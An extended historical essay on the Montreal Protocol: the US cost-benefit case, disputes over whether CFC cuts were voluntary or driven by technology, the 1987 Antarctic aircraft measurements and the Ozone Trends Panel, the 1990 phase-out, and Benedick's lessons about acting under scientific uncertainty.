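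The public's early reaction still affected the treaty a decade later. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and so endanger health, a standard that does not require proof of harm. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials feared by 1987 that if the talks failed, the courts would force the EPA under American law to impose cuts on American companies alone. This fear gave even a government hostile to regulation a reason to want other countries bound as well. The loss of the spray-can market had also helped make CFCs an unprofitable product that DuPont was willing to see limited.

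Politicians had little to fear from voters. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of nearly all these chemicals. Dialogue Earth cites a study of 36 policies in which public opinion influenced Congress more when people opposed a measure than when they supported it. Few people were demanding action on ozone, but few outside industry opposed it. American negotiators were ahead of their public in 1987 mainly in that they were paying attention to a problem most people had stopped thinking about.

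### Benefits and costs to the United States

Sunstein argues that the United States pressed for the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. He draws on the economist Scott Barrett, who holds that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the country even if no other nation joined. On this view, the treaty did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

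Official estimates put the benefits of controls far above the costs. In May 1987 Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers valued the benefit of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at $1,328 billion, for 992,900 American lives saved, against costs of at most $13 billion (Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*). He estimated that a further 30 per cent cut would save 78,700 more lives, worth $106 billion. In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), completed almost a year after the signing, the EPA put the benefits of the whole treaty to the United States at $3,575 billion and the costs at $21 billion. By the EPA's figures, which Sunstein quotes, acting alone would have brought the country benefits of $1,373 billion at the same cost.

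These calculations do not explain the original American position, because American delegates had already asked for near-total cuts in December 1986, five months before Moore's memo. The economists' work mattered later, when officials tried to retreat from that position. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group that reopened the scientific questions and opposed the second cut of 30 per cent. In February a White House aide, Paul Gigot, had asked whether the administration had "ever decided" that the science justified phasing down CFCs. At a meeting on 20 May, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality replied to such doubts that it was "quite late for a reversal".

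Reagan had to settle the matter. He wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers, and six days later he approved every option the State Department and the EPA had jointly supported. Nobody has established exactly what persuaded him. Benedick credited George Shultz, the secretary of state, while the National Security Archive thinks the economic analysis must also have played a major role. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also finds that economic arguments played a significant role. The Council of Economic Advisers had been sceptical at first, which probably gave its conclusion more weight among people who distrusted the EPA.

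Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, rejects Sunstein's account. He argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won the treaty despite the White House's long resistance, and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He gives more weight to other causes, such as American producers' wish to put European rivals under the same rules and the Greens' entry into West Germany's parliament. The chronology supports him on the origin of the American position, but it doesn't rule out that the economists were decisive in June 1987, when the administration might otherwise have abandoned the second cut.

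Sunstein's explanation works less well for Europe. He attributes British caution to the importance of CFC exports and the influence of ICI, but he also allows that European governments may have misjudged their costs and benefits, which makes it hard to test whether they followed their interests. The Community eventually accepted a 50 per cent cut, but late. According to Hansard (1988), the proposal to authorise its signature reached ministers only on 11 September 1987, five days before the signing, and they approved it by an urgent written procedure.

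National interest, as Sunstein uses it, still depended on unproven projections. Moore began his estimate "Given the current model projections of ozone depletion", and he assumed that people would do nothing to protect themselves from the sun. Without the projected ozone loss, there would have been no avoided deaths to count as a benefit. The estimates also reached much further ahead than any measurement could. Moore counted deaths among people born as late as 2075, and the EPA counted them up to 2165. Sunstein cites a worldwide figure of 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided by 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study. The EPA's figure was about five million for the United States alone, though over a period a century longer.

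The size of the ratio nevertheless explains why the uncertainty mattered so little. Suppose that the projected harm was either real in full or entirely imaginary, and let p be the probability that it was real. A freeze and a 20 per cent cut were worth their cost if

p × $1,328 billion > $13 billion

which holds whenever p is more than about 1 per cent. An official could think the models were almost certainly wrong and still favour the controls. Hammitt's threshold of 30 to 50 per cent was much higher because he compared acting at once with acting five to ten years later, while Moore in effect compared acting with never acting. The further 30 per cent cut was harder to justify. Moore thought it was probably worthwhile, but with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs, and he pointed out that it would come only after another review of the evidence.

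Sunstein's argument therefore weakens Benedick's claim about sacrifice more than his claim about uncertainty. The Americans believed they were getting a great deal of protection at very low cost. This is close to the weak form of precaution, which calls for cost-effective measures against serious threats. Their self-interest was also unusually generous, since most of the people it protected had not been born. Sunstein concedes that the relatively low discount rate behind the estimates implies some altruism towards future generations, though only towards future Americans.

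Barrett's figures also show why the United States still needed other countries. With no controls, ozone would fall by 15.7 per cent by 2050, compared with 10.4 per cent if the United States acted alone and 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 the loss would be 49 per cent with American action alone and 50 per cent with no controls, so unilateral cuts could only delay damage that an agreement could prevent. These figures, too, depend on long-range assumptions about growth in CFC use.

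### Cuts that states might have made anyway

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) make a more radical argument from self-interest in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. They contend that the CFC emission cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting on its own. If they are right, the parties may have agreed to cuts they were going to make anyway.

Their argument starts from the theory of public goods, benefits that nobody can be excluded from. Let Q be the total cut made by all countries, bᵢ the value to country i of one more unit of cuts, and cᵢ what that unit costs it. A country that takes the others' cuts as given will keep cutting until

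bᵢ(Q) = cᵢ

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can gain by changing its own cut alone. If the countries instead acted together for their common benefit, each would continue until its cost equalled the benefit to all of them:

b₁(Q) + b₂(Q) + … + bₙ(Q) = cᵢ

Countries acting alone therefore make some cuts, but too few, and richer countries cut more because they can afford to value protection more highly. Sandler and Murdoch tested this in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, an earlier version of the study, by regressing each country's cuts on its national income and two measures of its tastes. These three variables explained most of the differences between countries, and comparisons of countries' rankings gave similar results.

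A match with the theory does not show that the treaty was redundant. Large economies used more CFCs, so a treaty requiring the same percentage cut from everyone would also make their cuts larger. Countries may also have started early because they expected the protocol to bind them, as Sunstein points out, or because they had learned from the talks about the risk from CFCs and the cost of substitutes.

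The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found that the emissions data Murdoch and Sandler used were largely imputed, with compilers estimating many emissions that no country had reported. These data overstated the reductions compared with the figures governments gave UNEP. Wagner also argued that the method used to fill the gaps had helped create the close relationship between income and cuts.

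Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had used the same World Resources Institute data at the time, and that the UNEP figures also had faults. The first point is reasonable if the question is what governments believed about one another, but less convincing if it is how much each actually cut. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, used another method, comparing expected emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty had an effect.

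If Murdoch and Sandler are right, their result would undermine the case for crediting the treaty with the cuts in CFCs, but it would not refute the precautionary reading. A country that reduced CFCs on its own before anyone had proved harm was acting on the same uncertain projections as the negotiators, without waiting for other countries. Cuts made in 1988 or 1989 could also have been a response to evidence that arrived after the signing, so the exact dates matter.

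### Whether the technology came first

Another group of critics, associated with the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., argues that available technology made political agreement possible. In Dialogue Earth's account of this argument, Congress began in the 1970s with uses of CFCs that already had substitutes and left the difficult ones for later. DuPont had its 1980 patent and applied for more than 20 others around the time of the signing. As substitutes became more promising, each new restriction cost less and governments had less need for scientific certainty. The same article quotes Litfin's remark that substitutes and regulation were a chicken-and-egg problem, a description that fits the history better than the article's title does.

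The argument works well for spray cans. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants at once and save money, and in Europe, where they still used CFCs, this was an easy way to make part of the required cut. The argument works less well for the other uses. DuPont knew of compounds with suitable properties in 1980, but it had not finished testing their toxicity or built plants to make them. It estimated in September 1986 that this would take about five years, and in September 1987 that it would take five to seven, so the expected wait had not shortened during the negotiations. But the company now believed that there would be a market for the substitutes.

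American officials intended the controls to create that market. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wrote in the December 1986 EPA Journal that measures should be "technology-forcing" wherever possible, with strong incentives to develop substitutes. He added that governments would have to be prepared to act despite scientific uncertainty. A timetable that ran to 1998 suited both aims, because the deepest cut would take effect only after DuPont expected to have alternatives on sale.

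The negotiators did not have to know which alternatives would succeed. DuPont planned to sell the electronics industry a direct replacement for CFC-113, which manufacturers used to clean circuit boards. But according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the manufacturers quickly switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. An environmental manager at one large electronics firm said that "the writing was on the wall" and that his industry preferred to move at its own pace.

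## Proof after the signing, and what early agreement gained

On 16 September 1987, the day delegates in Montreal adopted the treaty, a NASA research plane flew south from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole and recorded what became the best-known evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The scientists released their first findings two weeks later. By the following March, another group had found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and in June 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. The treaty came so soon before the proof that it is fair to ask what governments gained by not waiting.

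### Flights into the hole

The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment was based in Punta Arenas, Chile. Its project scientist, Tuck (2017), recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that more than 200 people took part and that funding came to about $15 million, some of it from the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The planning was hurried. Early in 1987, researchers on a tropical mission realized that their plane could address the critical questions about the ozone hole if it carried two more instruments.

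That plane was the ER-2, a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane, which carried one pilot and 14 experiments at an altitude of about 20 kilometres, where the ozone loss was greatest. A converted DC-8 airliner flew lower but twice as far, and its instruments probed the hole mostly from below. The ER-2 made 12 flights between 17 August and 22 September, and the DC-8 made 13. On the first ER-2 flight, the pilot turned back at 67 degrees south because the air outside had reached −90°C, cold enough for the fuel to begin freezing. A NASA manager told Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, that if the plane's single engine failed over the sea, the pilot would probably survive for only a few minutes in the water.

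The scientists who set out for Chile still disagreed about the cause. The 1986 measurements at McMurdo had ruled out the solar explanation, because nitrogen dioxide inside the hole was the lowest that Solomon's team had seen anywhere. A team from Stony Brook, New York, had reported chlorine monoxide (ClO) at about a hundred times the usual level. But the team had to revise its nitrous oxide figures, and critics then distrusted its ClO figures too. Supporters of the dynamical explanation pointed out that ozone had also fallen at southern mid-latitudes, where the polar clouds do not form. "We don't know if it's chemistry, we don't know if it's dynamics," Watson told Zurer in August.

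The ER-2 could settle the argument about ClO because it measured the gas in the air it flew through. James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard supplied the instrument, and two other instruments on board recorded ozone at the same time. *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, a summary of the 12 flights, describes a consistent pattern in which ClO rose from about 10 parts per trillion at 55 degrees south to 50 at 60 degrees, then jumped tenfold within a few degrees of latitude near 65. Farther south, it kept rising slowly as far as the plane flew.

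Ozone did not follow this pattern at first. On 23 August it stayed almost level as the plane crossed the edge, according to NOAA's *Research Overview*. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, reported that ClO inside the edge was then at 800 parts per trillion, while ozone had fallen by only about 15 per cent. By 16 September the two gases changed in opposite directions, with ClO climbing to about 500 times its normal level and ozone plummeting as the plane entered the hole.

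### Why the pattern settled the cause

The August flights showed that most of the ozone was still there after the chlorine had become active, and that it then disappeared inside the region where ClO was high. Anderson said this took three weeks (Zurer, 1988, *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*). A single flight in mid-September would have been weaker evidence, because the same cold, isolated air might have had high ClO and low ozone for separate reasons. Air rising from the lower atmosphere could have diluted the ozone, but it would not have brought large amounts of ClO with it.

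Chemists could also explain the speed of the loss. Molina and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had proposed a cycle in which ClO reacts with itself:

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

M stands for any other molecule that takes part in the collision and comes out unchanged. Overall, two ozone molecules become three of ordinary oxygen. Like the bromine cycle, this one works without free oxygen atoms, but it needs light, so the loss begins when the Sun returns. By May 1988 scientists attributed about 80 per cent of the Antarctic loss to this cycle.

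Because two ClO molecules have to meet, the rate of the first step depends on the square of the concentration:

rate ∝ [ClO]²

A tenfold jump in ClO therefore speeds up the cycle a hundredfold, which helps explain why the hole had such a sharp edge. Tuck recalls that ozone inside the hole disappeared at a few per cent a day. At 3 per cent a day, 53 per cent of the original ozone would remain after three weeks (0.97²¹ ≈ 0.53).

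In *Free Radicals Within the Antarctic Vortex*, Anderson, Toohey and Brune (1991) later based the case against CFCs on the very high ClO inside the vortex, the fall in ozone as ClO rose, and the match between the measured rate of ozone loss and the rate calculated from the concentrations of ClO and its bromine counterpart. The third is the strongest evidence because it showed that known reactions, at measured concentrations, could account for the loss at about the observed rate. A correlation alone could be a coincidence, as critics could say of the match between ozone and CFCs in the 1985 British paper. Atmospheric dynamics remained part of the explanation, since the winds that circle Antarctica isolate the air and let it grow cold enough for the clouds to form.

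The first public account was more cautious than this. NOAA's *Publications* page dates the fact sheet of initial findings to 30 September 1987. In their end-of-mission statement, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)* (1989), the scientists called the findings preliminary and said they would normally have taken months or years to disclose them, but the public had a justified concern. The next day James Margitan of NASA told reporters in New Zealand that the hole had both chemical and dynamical causes. *Ozone layer loss worst on record*, an article in The Press of 2 October, reported that on 5 September ozone in one patch had dropped sharply within 24 hours, faster than any chemical process the team could think of.

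Nobody disputed the size of the loss. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, give the average October satellite reading at about 80 degrees south as 319 Dobson units in 1979 and 157 in 1987. The scientists presented their full results at Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988. Zurer reported from there that those who had argued for natural causes a year earlier had conceded, and Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* concluded that the data left no doubt about the role of CFCs.

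Tuck writes that the flights had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. This is hard to believe, at least of any official finding, because the ER-2 made its most revealing flight on the day of the signing. Delegates could, however, have read about older evidence. On 10 September Nature published an analysis linking chlorine to the hole, based on measurements from the 1986 expedition (JPL, *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone*, 1987). Barney Farmer, a JPL physicist on that expedition, said the evidence was not final but was "strong enough" (quoted in Time's *The Heat Is On*, October).

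Zurer wrote in 1988 that, in retrospect, the 1986 expedition had already supplied all the key data. Rowland thought so before the treaty was signed, telling her in August 1987 that the aircraft would measure how much each chlorine reaction contributed, not whether chlorine was involved. The dynamicists were not convinced until months after the signing, so a government that had promised to act on proof would still have had to decide which scientists needed to be convinced.

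### The Ozone Trends Panel

The flights explained the hole but did not show whether ozone was declining where most people live. Satellite data had suggested a global fall of about 1 per cent a year since 1979, much faster than the models predicted. In October 1986 NASA and four other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether the decline was real. Watson chaired it, and more than 100 scientists contributed, including Rowland and DuPont's Mack McFarland, whose modelling had helped to change the company's position in 1986. The panel announced its conclusions on 15 March 1988.

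Earlier assessments had reviewed published papers, but this panel reanalysed nearly all of the measurements themselves. The satellite instruments used a plate that scattered sunlight into them as a reference. The plate had degraded in space at a rate nobody could determine from the satellite data alone, so the panel adjusted the satellite readings to match those taken by ground stations at nearly the same time and place. Some ground instruments had not been carefully maintained, so the panel discarded the data from some stations and corrected the data from others for the dates on which operators had recalibrated or replaced an instrument. It then removed the effects of the solar cycle and of a roughly two-year alternation in tropical winds.

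In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the panel's report, Watson, Albritton and colleagues reported that column ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north fell by 1.7–3.0 per cent on an annual average from 1969 to 1986, and by 2.3–6.2 per cent in the winter months, December to March. This was the first well-founded finding of a loss over populated regions, and it came from the same kind of ground-based record that UNEP had described as flat fifteen months earlier.

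The models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8–2.0 per cent for nearly the same latitudes and years. The panel considered them broadly consistent with the measurements for the rest of the year. But the winter losses, like the Antarctic hole, were larger than calculated. The panel also rejected the satellite trend of 1 per cent a year, which it attributed to unjustified assumptions about the plate.

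The panel concluded only that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to the rise in trace gases, mainly CFCs. Its global figure, a loss of 2–3 per cent between 1978 and 1985 from the corrected satellite data, was weaker evidence of such a link. Solar activity had declined over the same seven years, and the panel calculated that this alone would have reduced ozone by 0.7–2 per cent. Zurer's article says that a global loss of about 2.5 per cent remained after allowing for natural variability, which is a stronger claim than the panel's summary supports.

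At Snowmass, Wayne Evans, a Canadian government scientist, attacked the corrections to the ground data as "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable". The objection was serious, because corrections made years later can create a trend as well as reveal one. The 1989 assessment extended the record by two years and found a winter loss of 3–5.5 per cent that no known natural process could explain. That result strengthened the panel's finding, but it relied on much of the same corrected data.

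### From a halving to a phase-out

DuPont responded first. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, the company said that it would stop making them. McFarland was on the panel, so DuPont's managers did not have to rely on outsiders to judge the work. The speed of the reversal suggests that the evidence influenced the decision, since the company's commercial interest in substitutes had not changed in three weeks. But the treaty had already made CFCs a shrinking business, and it is impossible to tell whether the same findings would have led DuPont to give up a growing one.

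The new findings also raised doubts about the treaty, which was not yet in force. By May 1988 only two of the 11 countries it needed, the United States and Mexico, had ratified it. Peter Usher, the UNEP official who had chaired the Würzburg meeting, told Zurer that the hole was occurring at about 3 parts per billion of atmospheric chlorine and that the treaty would let this rise to 6 or 7. Repairing the hole would take "almost a total ban". UNEP decided to finish the first review by mid-1989 instead of 1990. In October 1988 a working group in The Hague set up the four expert panels, more than two months before the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

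The panels had reported by the summer. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) states that the treaty had rested on a theoretical prediction of future ozone loss, and that research since then had demonstrated an actual loss caused by chlorine and bromine. The models behind the treaty had left out the reactions on cloud particles that caused this loss. Laboratory work suggested that similar reactions might take place on sulphate particles, which also occur at lower latitudes, especially after a volcanic eruption.

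According to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), the Antarctic hole had appeared when atmospheric chlorine reached 1.5–2 parts per billion and would not disappear until chlorine fell back to that level. Chlorine could not be brought below even its 1989 level without a complete or nearly complete phase-out of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The 1987 treaty did not cover the last two, which are industrial solvents.

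The technical panel found that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The first half of the reduction would cost little or nothing on balance, because it could come mostly from spray cans, flexible foams and more careful use of solvents. The economists expected the benefits of protecting ozone to far exceed the costs, though they could not quantify the benefits. They also warned that a transition in much less than ten years would force companies to scrap equipment early and might leave them with less efficient refrigerators. The experts could not agree on a timetable for halons, since no chemical substitute had equivalent properties.

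In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses of halons. The deadline for methyl chloroform was 2005. The parties also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change and classed HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes, as transitional. The ten-year timetable was close to the fastest that the economic panel thought sensible.

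### What the controls avoided

Calculations of a "world avoided" compare the ozone layer with what it would have become under weaker controls or none. The results depend heavily on which controls the modellers remove. Albritton and Kuijpers compare a future with no protection to one under the treaty and all its later amendments. UNEP's 1989 report compares the terms agreed in 1987 alone, assuming every country obeys them, with a wider phase-out. A more recent comparison, by Paul Newman of NASA's ozone research team, keeps the treaty but returns chlorine to its level of 25 years ago.

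| Controls assumed | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | Ozone-depleting gases at about five times their 1999 level, and UV-B doubled at northern mid-latitudes |
| The 1987 treaty only | 2050 | Chlorine at about 9 parts per billion, three times its 1989 level, with ozone losses of 0–4% in the tropics and 4–12% at high latitudes |
| Phase-out of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | After the phase-out | Chlorine steady at about its 1989 level, with the Antarctic hole returning each spring |
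| Actual controls, but with chlorine at its level of 25 years earlier | 2025 | An Antarctic hole more than 2.6 million square kilometres larger |

The first two results use different baselines, and UNEP's figures leave out the cloud reactions, so they can be compared only roughly. They suggest that the 1987 terms would have prevented a good part of the increase in chlorine without stopping it. Albritton and Kuijpers similarly write that the London phase-outs greatly slowed the projected growth in chlorine and bromine between 2000 and 2040, but that only the changes agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 implied that the total would peak. The total in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994. The decline that followed came largely from falling levels of methyl chloroform, which lasts only about six years in the air and which governments had left out of the 1987 agreement.

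The large benefits often credited to the Montreal Protocol therefore come from the whole series of agreements. None of these comparisons tests what would have happened if governments had signed the first agreement a year later.

Recovery has been slow, as expected from the long lifetimes of CFCs. The 2025 Antarctic hole peaked at 22.86 million square kilometres on 9 September, about 30 per cent smaller than the largest on record, according to NASA. It was the fifth smallest since 1992 and the 14th smallest in 46 years of satellite records. By contrast, NOAA ranked the 2026 hole among the ten largest it has monitored. Neither year is strong evidence of the trend, because the hole's size depends heavily on the weather in the stratosphere.

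Measurements of the chemicals inside the hole are a better guide. Lab Manager's *First Direct Proof of Ozone Hole Recovery Due to Chemicals Ban* describes a January 2018 study that used a satellite instrument to show that ozone destruction was decreasing because CFCs were declining. Old building insulation and landfills still release the banned chemicals. Scientists currently project that the Antarctic hole will recover by the end of the 2060s, according to *NASA and NOAA Rank the 2025 Antarctic Ozone Hole as the Fifth* (2025).

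### What a delay would have cost

With hindsight, governments could have waited half a year with little harm. The treaty did not limit production until July 1989 or require a cut until 1993. If the delegates had adjourned without signing in September 1987, they would have had the first aircraft findings in two weeks and the Trends Panel's figures in six months. They could then have met again, perhaps with DuPont already committed to leaving the CFC business, and signed a stronger treaty in time to start a freeze by 1990.

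A figure in UNEP's 1989 report makes it possible to estimate the damage. CFCs leave the air so slowly that each further year of emissions at the rate of 1989 would add about five years to the time chlorine needed to fall below 2 parts per billion. Suppose that the delay had moved only the freeze, from July 1989 to January 1990. If CFC use had grown by 2.5 per cent a year, as the Würzburg cases assumed, it would by then have been about 8 per cent above the 1986 level. The extra emissions would have been

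0.5 years × 8% = 0.04 of a year's emissions

which would have postponed recovery by about 0.2 years, or ten weeks. If the delay had instead pushed back every later step by six months, including the end of production, the world would have emitted an extra half-year's worth of CFCs. Recovery would then have come two and a half years later. That is a real cost in skin cancers and cataracts, but a modest one beside a recovery that takes the better part of a century.

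But this argument relies on dates that nobody knew in September 1987. The hole forms only once a year, so if bad weather or the loss of the ER-2 had spoiled the campaign, the scientists would have had to wait until the next southern spring. Even a successful expedition could leave the dispute unresolved, as the McMurdo results had just shown. The Trends Panel might also have found the ground records too poor to support any conclusion, as it did for the tropics and most of the southern hemisphere. By UNEP's rule, waiting five years at constant emissions would have postponed recovery by about 25 years.

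Governments reluctant to act could also have insisted on a measured increase in ultraviolet light where people live. Scientists did not observe a rise in UV-B under the Antarctic hole until the early 1990s, and outside the polar regions the first recorded increases date from between 1992 and 1997, in Albritton and Kuijpers's chronology. Waiting for that proof would have delayed the first controls past the date when the actual treaty had ended most CFC production in developed countries.

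The treaty also made it easier to respond when the evidence came. Governments had settled the base year, the method of counting different chemicals together and the terms for developing countries in 1987, and did not have to negotiate these again. Under the treaty, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. These decisions bound every party without a new round of ratification. Only chemicals not yet listed, such as methyl chloroform, needed a formal amendment.

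Industry had also started preparing. UNEP reported that, by July 1989, several large chemical companies were building plants to make substitutes. Fifteen CFC producers sponsored a study of the substitutes' environmental effects, which the World Meteorological Organization published with the 1989 scientific assessment.

It is uncertain how much time all this saved. Governments agreed the London phase-out 27 months after the Trends Panel's announcement, but they had negotiated the 1987 treaty in only nine months from the first session of the Vienna Group. A new negotiation that began in March 1988, with the cause of the hole settled and DuPont in favour, might have reached a phase-out just as soon. It might also have stalled over money for developing countries, which governments had to resolve in London even with a treaty in place.

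The better argument for signing early is that it protected against a long wait for proof while requiring little at first. The parties could review the evidence in 1990, three years before the first cut. If the aircraft measurements had shown that winds caused the hole, and the Trends Panel had confirmed that the ozone record was flat, the parties would by then have only frozen their use of CFCs for about a year.

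## The lessons Benedick and others drew about acting under uncertainty

Benedick thought that governments could apply what they had learned from the ozone talks to other problems. He argued this at length in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991, revised 1998) and drew on the book in *Contrasting approaches* (1999) to compare ozone with climate change. He returned to the theme in a 2001 address to the American Physical Society and in his 2005 Senate testimony. His central claim is that governments facing a grave threat may have to act on the balance of probabilities, because the damage could be irreversible by the time the evidence is beyond dispute. Most of his other lessons are about how to do this well and persuade other countries to join in.

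### Benedick's argument

Benedick started from the observation that nature does not always provide an early warning. He told the senators that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no effect on ozone, but that the spring ozone collapsed once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. His account makes the collapse sound more abrupt than it was, since Shanklin had found a steady decline over several years. The hole also served as a warning for the rest of the world. Still, damage can clearly grow much faster than its cause, and in such cases a record of no harm gives little assurance that harm will not follow.

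Benedick also distrusted demands for certainty. Industry had warned that restrictions would jeopardise nearly $400 billion of capital investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. In his view, some governments let commercial interests influence their reading of the science and used uncertainty as an excuse for delay. He advised politicians to be wary of companies that treat a remote danger as an unlikely one. That is sensible, but a minister cannot tell from a company's motives whether the science is right, and by 1987 some producers stood to gain from controls. It is more useful to ask whether a company holds its own forecasts, such as the warnings about jobs and investment, to the standard it demands of scientists.

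Most governments were unwilling to act first, so someone had to lead, and Benedick credited the United States and Tolba with doing so. American teams went to Japan and the Soviet Union to argue for controls, and the State Department quietly built ties with Belgium, Denmark and West Germany within the European Community. When Japan and the Soviet Union unexpectedly sided with the Americans at Montreal, the Community was isolated. Benedick also counted the spray-can bans of the 1970s as leadership. They cut emissions by about 30 per cent, and he doubted that governments would have accepted a formal target of that size at the time. It helped that few countries had to follow, because industrialised countries made 98 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1987 and used 88 per cent.

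Benedick argued that scientists had to work with negotiators and share responsibility for what their findings implied for policy, rather than simply publish them and leave the rest to diplomats. In the summer of 1987 he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science. He told the physicists that some officials who had tried to remove him as ozone negotiator liked the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. Some environmentalists feared that it would. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the following year, and Benedick thought its scientists had remained independent.

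Benedick was proudest that his delegation, at his insistence, never exaggerated the scientific case, which opponents could have used against it. The 1999 essay supports Watson's account of why the Americans left out the Antarctic hole. Scientists had also warned Benedick that relying on it could backfire. The hole had been smaller in 1986, and nobody could be sure that it was not closing. He contrasted this caution with the climate campaigns that followed the hot summer of 1988, when magazine covers showed the Eiffel Tower and the Empire State Building partly under water. The public lost interest after several cooler summers.

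He did not always follow his own rule. In 1999 and 2001 he described the expected consequences of ozone loss as "global and fatal" within decades. The steepest of UNEP's three growth scenarios projected a 10 per cent loss over 70 years. That would have meant many deaths from skin cancer, but "global and fatal" suggests something far worse.

Finally, Benedick argues that a treaty should be designed to be revised. By his account, American negotiators realised that the science did not justify a total ban and that other governments would not accept one, so they designed the protocol to proceed in small steps, with expert panels to reassess the evidence. This account is partly at odds with the American request in December 1986 for cuts of perhaps 95 per cent, although those cuts were also to come in stages. Over the following years the parties expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight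 to more than 90.

Benedick admitted that he had once misapplied the ozone lesson himself. In 1988 he took part in a conference in Toronto that called on industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The participants had reasoned that 1 per cent a year seemed achievable, so they multiplied it by 17 years and rounded up. He wrote that they had copied the percentage cuts in the Montreal Protocol but forgotten that national bans on spray cans had come ten years earlier.

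### The standard in American law

Benedick found a model for such decisions in the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress authorised the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Benedick said Congress had deliberately set a low threshold to balance scientific uncertainty against the risks of inaction.

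The phrase appears twice because the harm depends on two links, one from the chemical to the ozone layer and one from the ozone layer to people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official sees a 60 per cent chance that CFCs will thin the ozone layer, and a 60 per cent chance that such thinning would endanger health. Both expectations are reasonable, but the chance that both are correct is

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

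The official could therefore regulate a chemical that was more likely than not to be harmless.

Benedick illustrated the standard with Peterson's remark that chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty. But Peterson was asking for the strong form of precaution, whereas the Act still requires an official to have grounds to expect harm. The passage Benedick quoted from the Act sets no minimum probability of harm and does not mention the cost of controls, so two officials could accept the same projections and reach opposite decisions.

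### Tolba, Andersen and Farman

Tolba argued for urgency in 1982, while the Academy's estimates were falling. Morris reports that he told governments the hazard would be a legacy for future generations if observations over the next few years turned the theory into "unchallengeable fact". His argument depends more on how long any damage would last than on how likely the theory was to be true.

Stephen Andersen, an American who helped lead the treaty's technology and economics panel, gave engineers a larger role in his account. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe a strategy of "start and strengthen", in which governments begin with small controls and tighten them as they learn. From 1988 Andersen and others searched the world for specialists to join the panel, which had separate committees for sprays,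 foams, refrigeration, solvents, halons and methyl bromide, a pesticide. The members came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments and universities, and they knew which uses of a chemical could change and how quickly. Governments are often as unsure about the cost of controls as about the harm, and the panel reduced the uncertainty about cost.

Strengthening the controls was not automatic, however. Canan and colleagues also introduce an essay by Brian Gareau on the delay in phasing out methyl bromide. Agricultural interests held up the phase-out with the backing of Australia, Canada and the United States, which had all favoured strong controls on CFCs.

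Farman thought governments had been slow and timid. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990), he wrote that an end to the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He was harsher on the twentieth anniversary of the signing, when he called the treaty "a very poor return" for negotiations he dated from 1977, in *Unfinished business of ozone protection* (2007). Given the evidence from McMurdo, he could explain such weak measures only as a pre-emptive move to save the negotiators' credibility and give industry time to reorganise.

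Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, had already welcomed the treaty in October 1987 as a case of preventing a catastrophe instead of trying to repair one. But she also feared that it might be "too little, too late" (Meadows, 1987). She estimated the real cut at 30–40 per cent and expected atmospheric chlorine to rise by about 25 per cent even if everyone complied.

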